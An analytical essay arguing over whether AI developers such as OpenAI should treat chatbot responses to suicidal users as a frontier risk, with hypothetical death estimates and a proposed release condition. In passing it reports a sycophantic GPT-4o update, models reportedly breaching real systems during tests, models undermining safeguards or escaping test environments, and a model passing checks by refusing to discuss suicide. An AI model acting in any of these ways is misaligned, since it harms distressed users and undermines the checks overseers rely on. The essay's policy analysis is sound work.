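Self-harm meets the first criterion, plausibility, fairly easily. OpenAI asks only for an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. In this case, a person confides in a chatbot, the chatbot misses the danger or agrees that things are hopeless, and the person stops looking for help elsewhere. Families allege in court that such conversations contributed to deaths. The companies dispute this, but the criterion doesn't require a proven case. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

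It is harder to judge whether self-harm risk is measurable. OpenAI wants tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm, but its self-harm tests measure behaviour. Even if behavioural tests counted, someone would have to link their results to deaths, and none of the main independent tests followed people after their conversations. Biological weapons have the same problem, since nobody can check a virology score against real attacks. OpenAI is better placed to measure self-harm risk, because it can count bad replies in real conversations. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argues in DT Next's essay *Moral hazard* that people can already see and measure harm to users' mental health, unlike future dangers such as a model deceiving humans.

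Whether self-harm is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. Suicide is not new, and harmful material was available online in 2021. But no tool then held private, personal conversations with hundreds of millions of people every week, so a fault in one model's training could not affect them all at once. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots now encounter suicidal thoughts on a larger scale than clinicians do. Since OpenAI's criterion mentions scale, self-harm arguably meets it. A sceptic could fairly respond that nobody has shown that deaths have risen along with the number of conversations.

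### How many deaths would be severe

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If *N* people at risk use a chatbot and its replies have a fatal effect on a share *r* of them, the number of deaths is *N* × *r*. *N* is 1.35 million if we use NPR's figure for people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. No study has established *r*, so every share in the table is hypothetical.

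| Hypothetical share | Deaths among 1.35 million people | Thousands in total? | More than 50 in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 14 | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 135 | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,350 | Not quite | No |
| 1 in 675 | 2,000 | Yes | No |

A fatal effect on 1 person in 1,000 would mean 1,350 deaths, which is below OpenAI's level if "thousands" means at least 2,000. Including grave injuries could take the total above that level, and so could counting over a longer period, because different people are at risk at different times of the year. If ten million different people showed such signs in a year (an invented figure), a fatal effect on 1 in 5,000 would mean 2,000 deaths.

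Chatbots may also prevent deaths, for example by persuading someone to call a friend or a helpline, but nobody has measured that effect either. If they saved 1 person in 500 and caused the death of 1 in 1,000, there would be 1,350 fewer deaths overall. That would be a very good reason to keep chatbots available, but it wouldn't justify ignoring their harmful replies. Similarly, OpenAI tracks biological risks even though it expects the same capabilities to help people discover cures.

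Either effect would be hard to detect. If Robert Litman's estimate for people at high risk applied to all 1.35 million people OpenAI counts, between 40,500 and 54,000 of them would die by suicide over the next couple of years even if chatbots had no effect, though many are probably at lower risk. Another 1,350 deaths would raise that total by about 3%, and researchers would need a very large study to distinguish that change from chance.

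The last column of the table is "No" in every row because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and California's SB 53 both have a single-incident rule, under which only the number of deaths in the largest incident matters. Whether 1,350 or 135,000 people die separately, the largest incident has one death.

A sensible reason for such a rule is that when deaths are scattered, a developer can learn from the first ones and correct the product before more people die, which may be impossible after a large attack. But someone has to notice the pattern, which is difficult when the conversations are private and relatives may not find them for months.

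Scattered deaths have led to strict rules on other products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that medicines had to be approved before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed over 100 people. The victims died separately after taking the same product, and there were far fewer of them than the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

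OpenAI's last criterion, that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, partly conflicts with its severity criterion. A single death is irremediable but not severe in OpenAI's sense. Thousands of deaths over a year would be severe, but OpenAI could prevent many of them by correcting the model partway through. It began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update after only three days. The conflict doesn't defeat the case for including self-harm, though, because deaths in a pandemic also accumulate over months, and OpenAI still tracks biological weapons.

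OpenAI could therefore reasonably decide that self-harm doesn't qualify as a Tracked Category, mainly because of severity and measurability. Leaving it off the list of Research Categories is much harder to justify. Adding it would commit OpenAI to further research without delaying any release, and might produce the first good evidence on *r*.

### What inclusion would achieve

The first argument for full inclusion is the number of people involved, though most of them were probably in distress before they opened the app. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for their distress, but a release condition would apply to how the model replies, whatever caused the distress.

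Lawsuits and product fixes come too late for someone who has died, so it is better to find a dangerous fault before release. An opponent could answer that cars also cause deaths and nobody calls them a frontier risk. But carmakers have to meet safety standards before they sell a car. The comparison is a good argument against labelling self-harm a frontier risk, but it also supports requiring AI developers to meet a safety condition before they release a model.

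Including self-harm would also put the decision before a body that can recommend delaying a launch. But a developer can rewrite its own framework, so it is debatable how far this would bind the company. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said before it revised its framework in April 2025 that it would not release a model posing more than a "medium risk". Some experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories, while others, including Adler, were concerned.

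SB 53 has since made it harder for companies to break the commitments in their frameworks. California might not be able to enforce a chapter on self-harm, but a company's lawyers would have to consider that it could. Adding self-harm to a framework would therefore benefit the public more than it would have in 2025, but companies also have more reason to avoid doing so.

The remaining benefit of making self-harm a frontier risk domain is that the company would have to explain why a model with poor self-harm results is still good enough to release. There is a strong case for publishing that explanation, but the company could do so without changing its framework, so this benefit is a weak argument for adding the domain.

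Adler adds that a company hoping to build technology that could shape civilisation should first show that it can manage simpler risks. Managing one risk well doesn't prove much about another, because staff who can isolate a model capable of hacking may know little about suicide. But with either kind of risk, a company may have to delay a profitable product when the results are bad, and outsiders can learn something about its willingness to do so from how it handles the simpler one.

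### Capability and behaviour

An opponent of inclusion can argue that self-harm does not fit frameworks focused on capabilities, meaning what a skilled person can get a model to do. Developers worry most about capabilities for biological weapons because an attacker will try hard to get past a model's refusals. But a person at risk of self-harm may not be trying to get anything from the model, so developers have to worry about its behaviour, meaning what it usually does in ordinary use.

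Greater capability can make a chatbot safer for a suicidal user. A model needs a good understanding of people to recognise that a letter a user wants help writing may be a suicide note. The same understanding could also make it better at manipulating people. If a developer set a capability threshold for understanding distress, its most helpful models would cross it along with its most dangerous ones, so the threshold would not help the developer decide which to release.

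This argument is convincing against a capability threshold for self-harm, but not against a release condition, because developers already hold models back over their behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and holds back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Two of OpenAI's Research Categories also take a model's propensities into account.

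Opponents reasonably reply that behaviour matters in those cases because the model is also very capable. If a model tends to undermine its safeguards, for example, OpenAI's framework calls for stronger evidence only when the model has also reached a High or Critical threshold in a Tracked Category. A weak model poses little threat if it tries to escape its test environment, but it can respond to a suicidal person just as badly as a strong one. Self-harm would therefore be the first of OpenAI's domains in which behaviour alone triggered the rules, and OpenAI would have to change how the framework works, not just add a row to its table of thresholds.

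### Different safeguards and a wider scope

Many frontier safeguards would also do little for a suicidal user. Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't improve its replies, and limiting access to vetted customers would shut out most of the people who need a good reply. Halting development would be disproportionate to a harm that occurs when people talk to the model.

OpenAI already varies its safeguards by domain, so these differences matter less than they seem to. For self-harm, it could require safeguards only at deployment, such as reliable replies in long conversations and a helpline banner with a stated minimum detection rate.

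A more serious objection is that adding self-harm could make the frameworks lose focus. Google DeepMind (2025) says it designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity, and sharpened its critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. If self-harm became a domain, people could make similar cases for eating disorders, psychosis, medical errors and fraud. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would then have less time for models like Astra, in a year when OpenAI has twice interrupted training after security incidents.

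One way to limit this problem is to create a lighter procedure for less severe harms within the same framework, as Google DeepMind has since done. A developer could also set a minimum for total harm, such as admitting only risks that could plausibly kill more than a stated number of users in a year. Even so, self-harm and cyberattacks need different experts, tests and remedies, and one small committee is unlikely to be good at both. This is a good reason to keep self-harm out of the Preparedness Framework if OpenAI gives it equally strong rules elsewhere.

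### A separate framework with behavioural thresholds

Those rules could go in a second framework, for serious harms to individual users. Its thresholds would limit how a model behaves, for example by capping the rate of replies that encourage suicide, and the company would have to meet them before each release. The company could start with self-harm and add psychosis and emotional reliance as its tests improved. Google's launch thresholds for child safety suggest that a large developer can work this way.

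Managers might treat the second framework as less important than the first. They can easily overrule a committee that outsiders have never heard of, or reassign its staff. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving both frameworks the same route to the chief executive and the board. Its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework would be a convenient time to do this. Axios noted that most of the document dates from 2023, two years before OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent.

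State attorneys general have already asked for several parts of such a system. In a December 2025 letter, they made 16 demands of 13 companies and asked them to commit by 16 January 2026 (Attorneys General, 2025). They wanted safety tests before release, published results before each rollout, independent audits, and procedures for recalling a chatbot if its developer could not stop dangerous outputs. They also asked companies to name the executives responsible and to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to increase revenue.

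The letter is less useful as a rule on self-harm. Its main subject is "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and only two of its 16 demands mention self-harm. One is about preventing harmful outputs on children's accounts, and the other is for each company to have a protocol on when to report conversations to professionals, police or parents. The attorneys general want "reasonable and appropriate" tests but don't suggest a pass mark. A company could agree to all the demands and still release a model that responded badly to suicidal adults.

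### Incident reports and regular figures

Some of the demands resemble how companies handle security breaches. The Attorneys General want developers to publicly log harmful outputs and their corrections, set response times (such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs), and notify users who may have been exposed to harmful outputs.

Recent security incidents suggest why a public log could help. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Similarly, if one developer reported that its chatbot had stopped offering helplines after an update, others could check their own products for the same fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* draws a related lesson from aviation, where near misses often give early warning of later failures. For a chatbot, a near miss might be a dangerous reply to someone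 who then got help from a friend. Nobody would sue over it, so without a reporting system the public would probably never hear of it.

The attorneys general's definitions would need narrowing first. Their definition of a delusional output, one that is false or likely to mislead, would cover a wrong date in a history essay. A self-harm log should include only replies that encouraged self-harm, enabled it or ignored a clear disclosure of it. It should also leave out names and any detail that could endanger other readers. Notifying users is harder than after a data breach, because an automated message about a past crisis could upset someone who has recovered. Clinicians should help decide who receives a notice and how to word it.

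Regular statistics would show how common such replies are. Adler proposes public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already report on other safety problems. He criticised OpenAI's October 2025 figures for leaving out earlier data that would have shown whether things had improved. Georgetown Law (2025) also raised concerns that OpenAI did not commit to regular updates and warned that later figures might not be comparable. OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report could meet much of this demand if it covers self-harm in enough detail.

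Readers could easily misinterpret such a report, as the early figures show. In October 2025, Platformer put the number of people whose conversations indicate plans to harm themselves at 1.2 million a week, and NPR later put it at 1.35 million. Both figures are based on the same estimate of 0.15% of ChatGPT users, so the increase reflects only a larger number of users. A useful report would give the share of users at risk, the share of replies to them that broke the rules, and the margin of error for each. When OpenAI changed a definition, it could apply the old and new versions to the same month of conversations, so that readers could tell a real improvement from a change in method.

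### Guidance shared across the industry

Developers could also agree on common standards. In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people, including staff from AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, at OpenAI's New York offices. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics, and they made a shared benchmark a near-term priority. They also discussed having a trusted third party store sensitive conversations and share them with researchers, so that the data would not stay inside any one company.

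A shared benchmark would let people compare ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the same conversations, which the companies' system cards don't allow. Common guidance might also settle some disagreements over what a good reply contains. Saltz and Leibowicz describe research in which four licensed professionals defined five desirable behaviours: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific resource and inviting them to keep talking. Google's decision to end the conversation after a referral conflicts with the last of these, so companies would have to give up some existing practices to agree on a standard.

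It is uncertain whether they would. Saltz and Leibowicz say legal sensitivity and competition limit what companies share, and their project did not initially focus on enforcement. This kind of guidance can define good practice but can't stop a release. It would have more effect if a regulator or court adopted it, or if a company wrote it into its own release rules.

Independent auditors could then check whether companies followed the guidance. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, *Frontier AI Auditing* treats suicide as an emergent social harm, one of the four kinds of risk it covers. Its case for outside review applies well to self-harm, because developers have an incentive to approve a model in time for its launch. But auditors have incentives too, and the paper cites Enron, whose collapse showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. AI evaluators already rely on developers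 for access and sometimes for money.

### What one release condition would have to specify

To make a release depend on self-harm test results, a company would have to decide at least four things. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 conversations of varying length, held by an outside body, plus a separate set of harmless requests |
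| Pass mark | At most four severe failures, and an overall score no more than one point below the current model's |
| Decision body | A named committee that includes clinicians and has no responsibility for revenue |
| Consequence | No release until the model passes; a named executive must publish the reasons for any exception |

The test set has to be much larger than DistressBench or Anthropic's multi-turn tests, which have enough conversations to find common faults but not rare and dangerous ones. Suppose one model fails severely in 1 conversation in 1,000 and another in 1 in 10,000. If a developer ran 3,000 conversations and passed a model only if it had no severe failures, the worse model would pass about 5% of the time and the better one about three quarters of the time. With 10,000 conversations and up to four severe failures allowed, the worse model would pass about 3% of the time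 and the better one more than 99%.

Ten thousand conversations are too many for clinicians to write by hand, but they could write several hundred and check variations that a language model produced. The set should include teenagers, several languages, and people who only hint at their distress. It should also include harmless requests, so that a model can't pass by refusing to discuss suicide at all. An outside body should hold the conversations so that developers can't train on them.

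The pass mark sets a fixed limit on severe failures, because clinicians are more likely to agree on those, and compares overall quality with the current model's, because that is fairer than a fixed limit. The comparison needs a large test. If two equally good models score around 93%, chance alone could easily put them seven points apart on 100 conversations each. On 10,000 each, the gap would usually be less than one point.

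The committee should be independent of the people whose targets depend on the launch. Platformer observed that OpenAI would be trying to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users while making its products harder for everyone to live without. Someone responsible for making the products harder to live without is not in a good position to judge the work on emotional dependence. Clinicians on the committee would need votes and the right to publish a dissent. Georgetown Law questioned how independent the clinicians advising OpenAI are and whether they can influence what the company does.

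A failed test should delay a full release by default but still allow a limited one. For example, a model that passed only with the company's own instructions could launch in the company's app while other businesses waited for a version that passed without them. The rule would also have to cover updates to existing models, because a company can change a chatbot's behaviour without giving it a new name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If the company later found too many severe failures through live monitoring, it would return users to the previous model. It should warn them first where it safely can, because some may have become attached to the newer one.
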